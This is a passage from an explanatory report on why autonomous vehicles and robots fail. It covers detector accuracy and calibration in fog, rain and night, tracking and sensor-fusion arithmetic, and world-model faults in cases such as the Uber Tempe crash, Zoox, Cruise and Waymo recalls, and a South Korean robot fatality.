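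Fog seems to make detectors miss objects more often than misplace the boxes around them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested detectors that look for drones in the sky. Denser fog reduced the number of drones found and the scores they received, but the correct boxes still overlapped the true ones by about 75% (shared area divided by combined area) at every fog level. That figure excludes boxes too far off to count as correct.

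### Camera detectors in real bad weather

Early corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C (2019) added artificial noise, blur or fog to clean images. According to *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), these benchmarks showed that image classifiers with high accuracy on clean images can lose much of that accuracy on corrupted ones. Recent tests of driving software also use images taken in real bad weather.

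In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of US driving footage. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on ACDC, a set of driving pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Three detectors were from the fast YOLO family. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections.

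Night reduced mAP by 50 to 63%, depending on the detector, rain by 19 to 35%, and snow by 16 to 24%. Fog reduced it by at most 3%. The fog pictures contain only 23 buses, and every detector found buses better in fog than in clear weather, so this result does not show that fog is harmless. Mahin and colleagues' clear-weather pictures did not come from ACDC, so the reductions include any effect of different cameras and places. The reductions of 73 to 91% for trucks at night are based on only 22 trucks.

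Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The main problem for one of the YOLO detectors was missed people. Its recall for people fell from 54% in clear weather to 32% at night, while its precision rose slightly, from 74% to 78%. Faster R-CNN also produced many false objects. At night, only 18% of the boxes it labelled as cars were correct, compared with 48% in clear weather.

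In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center found a pattern similar to YOLO's. They trained a YOLO and a DETR detector to find pedestrians in BDD100K. They described each image by properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and trained a small network to estimate how typical that combination was of the training images. On untypical images, the YOLO detector missed more pedestrians, but those it reported were usually real. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, it found on average 43% of the pedestrians in an image, with a precision of 99.6%. Kees and colleagues point out that a second sensor can check a reported pedestrian, while a missed one goes unnoticed.

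They also added six artificial faults (darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a defective shutter) to five images, at ten strengths each. The quality estimate reacted to all six. This part of the study tested only the estimate, not the detectors, so it doesn't show which fault causes the most missed pedestrians.

### Why the confidence score can stay high

Detection scores look like probabilities, and many programs treat them that way. During training, the network learns to give high scores to correct boxes and low scores to wrong ones, but only on the training images. This doesn't ensure that scores will fall when an image is unlike any the network was trained on.

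A network can give a class a high score even when the evidence for it is weak. Many networks calculate scores in their last layer with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the classes' raw values. If a clear image gives "pedestrian" a raw value of 6 and "cyclist" a raw value of 3, "pedestrian" scores e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³) ≈ 0.95. A smeared image that gives them raw values of 3 and 0 produces the same score. Real detectors usually have a class for "no object" or score each class separately, which helps when all the evidence fades but not when a reflection adds misleading evidence.

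Researchers check confidence scores by calculating the expected calibration error. They sort the detections into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of detections that were correct. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. If a bin holds 100 detections with an average score of 0.9 and 70 of them are correct, its gap is 0.2.

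The results for corrupted images are mixed. In the test by Mahin and colleagues, calibration error rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.28 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR. For the YOLO detectors it stayed below 0.022 and was slightly lower in bad weather than in clear weather. *COD10K-C* (2026), a test of networks that find camouflaged objects, reports an increase from 0.024 to 0.039 under artificial corruption for the model with the best calibration on clean images. Overconfidence under corruption is therefore a risk, but its size depends heavily on the detector. DETR's figures are poor evidence about transformers in general, because it was by far the weakest detector in clear weather (mAP 0.28, against 0.68 for the best). The shared training settings may not have suited it.

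Calibration error also doesn't account for missed objects, since it covers only the boxes that a detector outputs. The YOLO detector that found far fewer people at night had a lower calibration error at night than by day. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) notes that detections may disappear under strong degradation, which makes a quality estimate based on them less reliable.

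### The price of a lower threshold

A lower threshold recovers some missed objects but lets in more false ones. Suppose a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm. If a box is real with probability *p*, discarding it has an expected loss of λ*p* and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the software should keep any box with *p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 9, that means keeping every box with a probability of at least 10%. The rule is less reliable when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

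Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. They chose a threshold on clear-day images that let a YOLO detector miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Getting back to 20% required thresholds so low that the detector produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. They used a general-purpose detector not retrained on driving images, so a robotaxi's detector may well do better.

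Kees and colleagues lowered the threshold only when image quality was poor. This raised the YOLO detector's average recall from 43 to 47% and reduced its precision from 99.6 to 98.4%. Part of the gain in recall may have nothing to do with image quality, because their formula gives even an image of typical quality a threshold of about 0.5. They compared it with a fixed threshold of 0.7, but a fixed 0.5 would have been fairer. Kees and colleagues acknowledge that with a completely ruined image the system would always report a pedestrian, and the car would never drive.

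### Late confirmation and lost tracks

A tracker links detections from successive images. To keep false objects from reaching the planner, it may confirm an object only after three detections in a row. If a false object has a 10% chance of appearing in each image, independently of the other images, it has a 0.1% chance of appearing in three given images. The rule also delays the confirmation of real objects.

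Suppose the detector finds a real object in each image with probability *p*, and E*ₙ* is the expected number of images until it has found the object *n* times in a row. Once it has *n* − 1 in a row, it needs one more image, and with probability 1 − *p* that image is a miss and the count starts again. This gives E*ₙ* = E*ₙ*₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *p*)E*ₙ*, or E*ₙ* = (E*ₙ*₋₁ + 1)/*p*. Starting from E₀ = 0, the result for three detections is

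E₃ = 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ = (1 − *p*³) / ((1 − *p*)*p*³).

Reducing the chance of detection, *p*, by just over a third, from 0.95 to 0.60, nearly triples the expected wait, from about 3.3 images to about 9.1. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers about 8 metres during the shorter wait and 23 metres during the longer one.

The formula also works for lost tracks if *p* is the chance of a miss. If the detector misses an object in 5% of images, a tracker that deletes the object after three misses in a row keeps it for an average of 8,420 images, or 14 minutes. If the detector misses it in 40% of images, the average falls to about 24 images, or 2.4 seconds.

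These calculations assume that each image is an independent attempt. But successive images show the same clothes through the same dirty lens, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. Suppose half of all pedestrians wear light clothes and have a detection chance of 0.95 per image, while the other half wear dark clothes and have a chance of 0.25. The average is again 0.60. The car needs 3.3 images on average to register someone in the first group and 84 for someone in the second, during which it travels 210 metres. The real delay would be shorter because people become easier to detect as the car approaches. Still, an average detection rate can hide a group of people whom the car registers far too late. Correlation between images also weakens the protection against false objects, since a reflection can easily last for three images.

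### Combining a good sensor with a bad one

Combining sensor measurements, or sensor fusion, can reduce errors if the software weights each sensor correctly. Suppose a lidar measures distance with a typical error of 0.2 metres and a camera with an independent error of 0.4 metres. The best weights are 80% for the lidar and 20% for the camera, which give a combined error of about 0.18 metres, slightly better than the lidar alone. If dirt then raises the camera's error to 2 metres and the software keeps the old weights, the combined error becomes √((0.8 × 0.2)² + (0.2 × 2)²) ≈ 0.43 metres, more than twice that of the lidar alone.

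A similar problem arises when the software decides whether an object exists. If a degraded camera detects a pedestrian 60% of the time and a lidar 90%, and their misses are independent, software that requires a detection from both finds the pedestrian only 54% of the time. Accepting a detection from either sensor raises this to 96%, but the software then also accepts the false detections of both.

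Modern networks learn how to combine sensor data during training. If they always receive good data from both sensors, they may come to depend on both. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) compared three networks that merge camera and lidar data into a view from above. These were BEVFusion, a well-known design; SB-BEVFusion, their modification of it, which they also trained on examples with one sensor missing; and UniBEV, which aligns the data differently. They used nuScenes, a set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and its detection score, which combines mAP with the accuracy of properties such as position and speed.

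| Data given to the network | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors intact | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.685 |
| Lidar only | 0.536 | 0.696 | 0.653 |
| Cameras only | 0.107 | 0.244 | 0.424 |
| Both, with severe loss of lidar beams | 0.305 | 0.319 | 0.398 |
| Both, in severe artificial fog | 0.345 | 0.357 | 0.365 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion almost stopped working (mAP 0.011), although all six cameras were intact. The cameras still delivered useful information. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) reports an mAP of 0.326 for a detector built for cameras alone, and 0.328 for a fused detector that had lost its lidar but had learned to adjust how it combined its parts. This comparison is rough because the networks also differ in other ways.

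UniBEV scored slightly lower with a severely degraded lidar (0.398) than with no lidar (0.424). The fog results suggest a much larger effect. SB-BEVFusion scored 0.357 in severe fog but 0.696 with the cameras removed. Essl and colleagues label this corruption "camera fog" but do not make clear whether the lidar data were also foggy. If the lidar data were clean, ignoring the cameras would have nearly doubled the score. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) likewise warns that fusion with a failed sensor may often do worse than a single working sensor.

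Losing lidar usually reduces these networks' accuracy more than losing the cameras does. *MambaFusion* (2026), a network whose developers randomly removed sensors during training, kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that corrupted lidar data reduced accuracy more than corrupted camera data did in all the models it compared. These networks had learned to use lidar, so the results do not settle whether a car could drive safely with cameras alone, a dispute that a later section covers.

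Fusion helps least when the same weather affects both sensors. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-lidar detector called Focals Conv-F on KITTI-C, a benchmark with 20 artificial corruptions. Its average precision for cars was 85.9 on clean data. Random noise in the camera images reduced it to 81.4, and similar noise in the lidar data reduced it to 81.5. Fog reduced it to 45.1 and snow to 34.6. Some of the difference may come from how strong the benchmark makes each corruption, but when only one sensor was noisy, the detector could still use the other.

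### Does training on corrupted data solve the problem?

Neural networks generally work best on data similar to their training data, so one remedy is to include fog, noise and dirt in the training, and there is good evidence that this helps. In the drone test, the detector trained only on clear skies made no confident correct detections from the fourth fog level upwards, while the one trained with fog still gave many drones confidence scores near 0.8 at every level.

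Thai and colleagues added small modules to the detector Focals Conv-F to repair its internal data. They trained the modules on artificial corruptions and left the original detector unchanged. Precision rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog, with no loss on clean data. Training used only the three mildest of five corruption levels, but testing used all five, so the benefit extended at least somewhat beyond the training conditions. In both fog and snow, the repaired detector still scored more than 25 points below its performance on clean data.

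The gains can be much smaller for kinds of corruption not seen in training. Essl and colleagues trained SB-BEVFusion for missing sensors but not for corrupted ones. With the cameras missing, it scored 0.696, against BEVFusion's 0.536. In severe fog, the difference was only 0.012. Across five kinds of corruption at three levels, it kept an average of 76.8% of its score on clean data, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion.

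Many methods for robust fusion focus on corruptions defined in advance, according to *SARFusion* (2026), and this limits what their published results can show. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network* therefore reports results for known and unknown corruptions separately, and its developers found that it also did best on the unknown ones. Kees and colleagues object that training on faulty data works only up to a certain severity and makes a network worse on clean images. Results from Thai and colleagues contradict the claim about clean images, at least for small repair modules.

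Training on corrupted data is worth doing, but the experiments don't show that it solves the problem. Developers can't list every combination of dirt, weather and light in advance, and training can only teach a network to make better use of weak evidence. If fog has absorbed every echo from a pedestrian, the lidar data contain no evidence of that person.

### The Zoox smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi without passengers encountered heavy smoke in Las Vegas (location from Quartz, 2026). According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had closed off with cones. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote Zoox employee, and the emergency crew placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

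Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind, but it still recalled the software on all 105 vehicles, which had been in use since 23 April. In its first filing, which NHTSA received on 8 July, Zoox mentioned a temporary measure to keep the vehicles away from active fires. This in effect narrowed their operational design domain until Zoox released new software on 15 July. A week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US road safety official had criticised a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

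The filing describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" and mentions no broken or dirty sensor. A sensor that could see through smoke might have prevented the event, but Zoox changed only the software. If the update works, the existing sensors must provide enough information to recognise smoke. That makes a sensor fault unlikely and a performance insufficiency or a software bug more likely.

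It is harder to tell whether the recogniser or the response was at fault. The recogniser may have failed to detect the smoke, or detected it too late. The hard braking shows that the vehicle eventually reacted to something, but the filing doesn't state whether this was the smoke, a fire engine or a person. Or the recogniser may have detected the smoke in time, but the planner had no suitable rule for it. The update "enhances existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke", which fits either explanation or both.

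The vehicle's logs could probably settle the question. If the world model contained smoke before the vehicle entered the scene, the fault was in the vehicle's response. If it didn't, either the recogniser missed the smoke or the world model had no adequate way to represent it. Zoox writes that it investigated the root cause, but left the field for the cause blank in both versions of the filing.

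## Faults in how the machine represents the world

If the Zoox robotaxi's world model had no adequate way to represent smoke, it had a knowledge-representation fault. This is a world model that cannot express, or wrongly expresses, something the task depends on. Such faults take several forms, and one accident can involve more than one of them:

- Missing category: the world model has no entry for a kind of thing. The delivery robot that fell into a hole could store objects standing on the ground, but not missing ground.
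- Wrong property: the category exists, but the software attaches a wrong fact to it, such as that hitting a pole does little damage.
- Discarded history: the software drops an object's past positions when the object's label changes.
- Outdated or incomplete map: the map shows a lane that roadworks have closed, or omits a kerb.
- False assumption about behaviour: a built-in rule, such as "a trailer follows the vehicle that pulls it", doesn't hold in the case at hand.

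One way to distinguish these faults from perception errors is to ask whether perfect sensing would have prevented the failure. If the machine still does the wrong thing when the sensors and recogniser fill in every entry in its world model correctly, the entries themselves are inadequate. But the world model can be at fault even when perfect sensing would have prevented the failure, as a clean camera image would have done for the delivery robot.

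The line between a bad world model and bad reasoning is less clear. For example, the rule that people keep walking in the same direction could count as knowledge or as a way of drawing conclusions. Here, a rule that the software always applies to a given kind of object is part of the world model. A wrong conclusion from adequate facts and rules is a reasoning error, which the next section covers.

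### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented case is the death of a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when one of Uber's Volvo test cars struck her at 39 miles per hour. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

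The sensors worked. Uber had calibrated them five days earlier, the system logged no sensor failure on the trip, and the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away. What the software made of her after that is in the data that NTSB recovered:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path |
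| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
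| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and it registered an emergency but suppressed any emergency braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The employee, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed by about 5 miles per hour before the impact, mostly for a right turn at the next junction on its route.

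Several design choices together produced this sequence. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software expected them to stay where they were. Pedestrians near a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing, but those elsewhere had no explicit goal.

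This last gap is the system's best-known flaw. NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but the gap's role in the crash is less direct than that suggests. According to the same report, the software could use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, so the rule for pedestrians never applied to her. NTSB attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, which would mean that the software used location to decide what an object was, but the report doesn't explain how this worked.

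Discarding the history affected the prediction more directly, because calculating a speed takes at least two positions. Each time the label changed, the software ignored all earlier positions and treated the woman as standing still until it had collected new ones under the new label. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person moves about 3.6 metres in 2.6 seconds, which is about the width of a lane. The prediction of "standing still" at 2.6 seconds was therefore wrong by about a lane, enough to place her beside the car's path instead of in it.

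When the system did keep a label for a moment, the goal it assigned with that label caused a different error. It assigned a bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along the lane, as bicycles normally do, but a person was pushing this one across.

If the software had kept the positions from the first second of lidar tracking, it could have calculated her sideways movement about 4.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 80 metres away. Braking gently at 3 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second takes 20² / (2 × 3) ≈ 67 metres, so the car could have stopped in time without emergency braking.

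The one-second suppression also attracted much criticism. Uber had introduced it to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. But removing the suppression alone would have changed little, because two other rules restricted braking. The software could not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increase its braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If it could not avoid a collision within those limits, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

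Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. If the software had braked at once, as hard as its limits allowed, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour, by a rough calculation. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. Under those rules, the same calculation gives about 23 miles per hour. Emergency braking could reduce the harm, but Uber's software needed a correct prediction earlier to avoid the collision.

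The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

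Uber also changed its path prediction so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber itself ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Because the new version had other changes and also recognised her correctly, the test doesn't show whether keeping her history would have been enough with the old recogniser.

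Perception and representation were both at fault in the crash. Perfect sensors alone would not have prevented it, because the software still could not have carried an object's position over when its label changed. A recogniser that consistently returned "pedestrian" probably would have prevented it, as would a world model that kept the object's position across label changes.

Neither appears in the NTSB's statement of probable cause. The board attributed the crash to the employee, who was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact. The board's findings do include the software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path, as a known kind of limitation that Uber had failed to manage.

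### A bus, a pickup and a pole

Three US recalls show other forms of the fault. The filings are short and come from the companies. In all three, the cause field contains only "NR" ("not reported"), so the classification has to rely on the description of the defect and the repair.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's software at first perceived both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software kept assuming that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would move with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to The Robot Report.

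Remembering a hidden object is usually an advantage, and the Tempe software would have done better with more memory. Here the software kept an outdated estimate of the bus's hidden front section and used it to predict how the visible rear section would move. A sensor that could see through the bus would have helped, but the car didn't need one because the rear section was slowing in plain view. It is unclear from the filing whether the software measured that slowing and overrode it or gave it too little weight. If it had the right measurement and a sound rule for buses, this was a reasoning error. The filing's references to the "anticipated behavior" of the front section make a built-in assumption more likely. Cruise had introduced the relevant code on 12 January and replaced it in all 300 affected systems two days after the collision.

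Towed vehicles usually follow in the track of the vehicle towing them, but in the second case one did not. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled from the centre turn lane into the lane beside it. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo explains that its software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and out of the towing vehicle's track. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

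Neither account specifies what the software wrongly predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the truck, or that it would drive off in the direction it was pointing. In either case, the cars probably detected the pickup well enough but lacked a correct model of how a truck and the vehicle it tows move together. The second collision also shows a difference from human drivers, who would each have made a separate judgement about the tow truck, whereas both cars ran software with the same gap. Waymo had installed the fix on all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

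In the third case, the map and the software were both deficient. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
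3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

The filing does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Without such an estimate, a car would brake for harmless objects such as drifting leaves. The car had therefore detected the pole but assigned it the wrong property. Waymo's update improved the response to "pole or pole-like permanent objects" in general, which suggests that the software had a bad value for the whole class of objects, rather than that the car saw one pole poorly. One could still call this a perception error, since the perception system assigned the score.

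Waymo also added the missing road edges to its map. According to the filing, this brought the map up to Waymo's own specifications, which it had not met before. Either repair would probably have prevented this collision, but making both was sensible because the map might also lack a road edge near another pole.

More recent filings are no easier to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) described Waymo cars that might enter freeway construction zones at speed. It attributed this to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so the fault could lie in reasoning, perception, the world model or some combination. Waymo's flood recall two months earlier is covered in the next section because the cars had detected the danger.

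### The man and the box

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and was checking whether this one was working properly. The robot was used to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets. Its arm pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

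An early report, Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, said police believed the robot's sensor had mistaken the worker for a box. The Korea Times (2023) carried a similar account from the Yonhap news agency, which also cited police. The story spread abroad, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023) in its entry on the case.

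The police contradicted this account two days after the accident. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the Goseong police station, said the robot was not an advanced, AI-powered one but a machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. A second officer, speaking anonymously, said security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it, and rejected the idea that the robot had confused a human with a box. The police were then still examining possible technical defects and human error, and none of these reports gives the final result.

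Despite the correction, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo still presented the confusion as fact in a 2026 article, *‘로봇 직원’ 때문에… 年 2.4명꼴 목숨 잃었다*, and misdated the accident to July.

If the footage shows what the anonymous officer described, the sensor may have made no error. It registered a box that was in front of it, and the robot handled that box as it handles any other. The robot had no way to register that a person was holding the box.

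The other possibility is that the man's body triggered the sensor. Whether that is a misperception depends on what the sensor's signal means. If it means "there is a box here", the signal was false and the robot made a perception error of the false-object kind, but if it only means "something of about this size is blocking the beam", the signal was true. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem and usually discuss it with the example of frogs that snap at any small dark moving thing. A simple sensor's construction doesn't settle which meaning is right, and at best the designer's intention does, since the plant evidently used the signal to find boxes.

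Even on the first reading, "mistook a man for a box" is misleading, because it implies that the robot could have recognised a man. As the police described it, the robot could register only a box or no box, and "no box" would not have meant "person" either. A better sensor might have kept the arm still at that moment, but the arm could still have hit him during its next movement. In both versions, the lack of a category for people is the more important fault. Supplying one doesn't require a trained recogniser. South Korean rules require a fence at least 1.8 metres high around industrial robots or, where that is impractical, devices such as pressure mats. A mat that stops the arm gives the machine a crude but useful way to register that somebody is there.

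Other accidents fit this explanation better than one about faulty recognition. Segye Ilbo counts 26 deaths involving industrial robots in South Korea from 2014 to 2024. About 60% of the accidents happened during repairs, inspections and similar non-routine work, and in about 83% of those nobody had stopped the robot first. In September 2026, a robot arm at a food factory in the same county crushed another man in his forties during an inspection. According to Seoul Shinmun's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026), a colleague had apparently restarted the machine, believing the man had already come out. The machine had no means of correcting the colleague's mistake.

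### Can a system without written categories have such faults?

In all these cases, somebody had written down a category, a rule or a map, or had failed to. That suggests an argument for end-to-end systems:

1. A knowledge-representation fault is a category, property or rule that a developer omitted or got wrong.
2. In an end-to-end network, developers write no categories, properties or rules. Training forms whatever internal features reduce the network's errors.
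3. Training can form any feature that the task requires, including ones no developer would have thought of.
4. Therefore an end-to-end network cannot have a knowledge-representation fault. If it fails, the cause must be its sensors or too little training.

A network that processes a sequence of images without labeling objects couldn't erase an object's history because its label changed, the way the software did in the Tempe crash. It also doesn't need a list of object types, which somebody might forget to extend.

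The first premise, however, makes the conclusion true by definition. A machine on the road or in a warehouse needs to distinguish the situations that call for different actions, no matter who or what drew the distinctions. The second premise is mostly right, although developers still choose the sensors, the training data and the outputs. Evidence matters most for the third premise, because training can form a feature but may not.

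Lifting an object shows what is at stake. Suppose a gripper holds a carton between two fingers, each pressing with force *N*. Friction can carry up to 2μ*N*, where μ describes how well the surfaces grip. To lift a mass *m* with an upward acceleration *a*, the fingers need

*N* ≥ *m*(*g* + *a*) / 2μ,

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.4 and *a* = 2, a full carton of 1 kilogram needs about 15 newtons from each finger. An identical-looking carton that weighs 0.2 kilograms needs 3. A grip of 3 newtons would drop the full one, and 15 might crush the other. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, make the general point that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the physical state of things. They add that reasoning in language leaves out forces, friction and timing, so a plan can be correct in words and still break something.

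*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) tested whether seven widely used vision-language-action models, a kind of end-to-end system, represent the physical properties of objects. Its first test was decoding, in which researchers try to predict a property, such as an object's mass, from the network's internal activity. Mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size were harder to decode than category, material, sound and price in almost every part of the models.

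Decoding is indirect evidence, because a property may be present in a form the decoder can't detect, and a network may contain information that it never uses. The study therefore also checked whether the robots moved differently when an object's physical properties changed. Three of the models adapted in some way. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but none of the models did. Lifting slowly reduces *a* in the formula above, and therefore the grip a heavy object needs.

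This weakness has two possible explanations, which lead to different remedies. One attributes it to the source of the models' knowledge. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recorded robot movements. *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a survey, calls the lack of direct experience with the physical world these systems' most fundamental problem. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that the part trained on images and text cannot encode mass, friction or contact geometry at any scale, because objects that look identical can behave differently and the training data never include what happened when somebody touched them.

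That argument holds for the two cartons, because no photograph shows how they differ, but it is too strong for objects in general. Text and pictures contain plenty of evidence that bowling balls are heavier than balloons, and a network could learn such averages without lifting anything. The decoding study supports this objection, since physical properties were easier to decode from the language-processing part of the models before robot training than after it. The original networks evidently held some of this information, and learning to control a robot made it less accessible.

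So the second explanation, that robot training doesn't reward the right distinctions, deserves at least as much weight. If most recorded objects are light and sturdy, one way of gripping works for nearly all of them, and a network that ignores mass makes hardly any more errors than one that represents it. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change that, but recordings in which identical-looking objects need different handling might, provided that the network also receives measurements that reveal the difference, such as the load on the robot's joints. Without such measurements, the network lacks the information to tell these objects apart, however good its world model is.

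Training can also produce false assumptions that nobody wrote. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) altered the internal activity of five vision-language-action models over more than 420,000 trial runs, most of them in standard simulated test environments. All five models encoded the instruction, but in four of them vision outweighed it whenever the scene alone suggested a goal. These four behave as though the scene determines the task, which is a reasonable assumption if each training scene came with only one instruction. A robot that has always put the cup in the sink in a particular kitchen may do so again when somebody asks it to put the cup on the table. Unlike the assumption about buses that Cruise's engineers could find in their code, this one is not in a line of code that can be corrected.

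Engineers may still be able to locate and change some of what a network represents. In the same study, researchers inserted activity associated with one task into a network controlling a real robot arm, while the prompt named another task. The arm switched to the inserted task in all 26 runs in one orientation and in 18 of 26 in another. It never switched without an insertion or when the inserted activity was random. To correct a fault this way, engineers would first have to suspect the right one, since there is no list of categories to check for gaps.

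Another remedy is to add a separate check that each proposed movement is physically possible and stable. *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026) observes that most of these models propose movements from learned correlations without such a check, and it adds one that operates while the robot is running. The check needs its own representation of mass and contact, so it brings back some of the modelling that end-to-end design was supposed to make unnecessary.

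All of this evidence comes from robots that handle objects, and it doesn't transfer directly to cars. Driving rarely depends on how fragile something is, and a car's sensors can measure most of what matters, such as speed and distance. But a driving network also learns only the distinctions that reduce its error on the training data, and some of those distinctions seldom come up in ordinary driving. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, according to the NTSB. Training data from all those trips would have included many bicycles moving along their lanes, but perhaps hardly any being pushed across the road at night.

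## Errors in reasoning and choice of action

A machine can have adequate information about its surroundings and still do the wrong thing. A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion or choice of action drawn from information that was adequate for the right one. There are four main kinds:

- Wrong inference about the past: the software draws a false conclusion about what has just happened, such as taking a frontal collision for a side impact.
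- Wrong prediction: the software has the positions and speeds of two road users who are heading for the same spot, but doesn't conclude that they may collide.
- Wrong ranking of risks: the software avoids a small danger by accepting a larger one.
- Misplaced rule: the software follows a sensible rule in a situation that the rule's authors did not have in mind.

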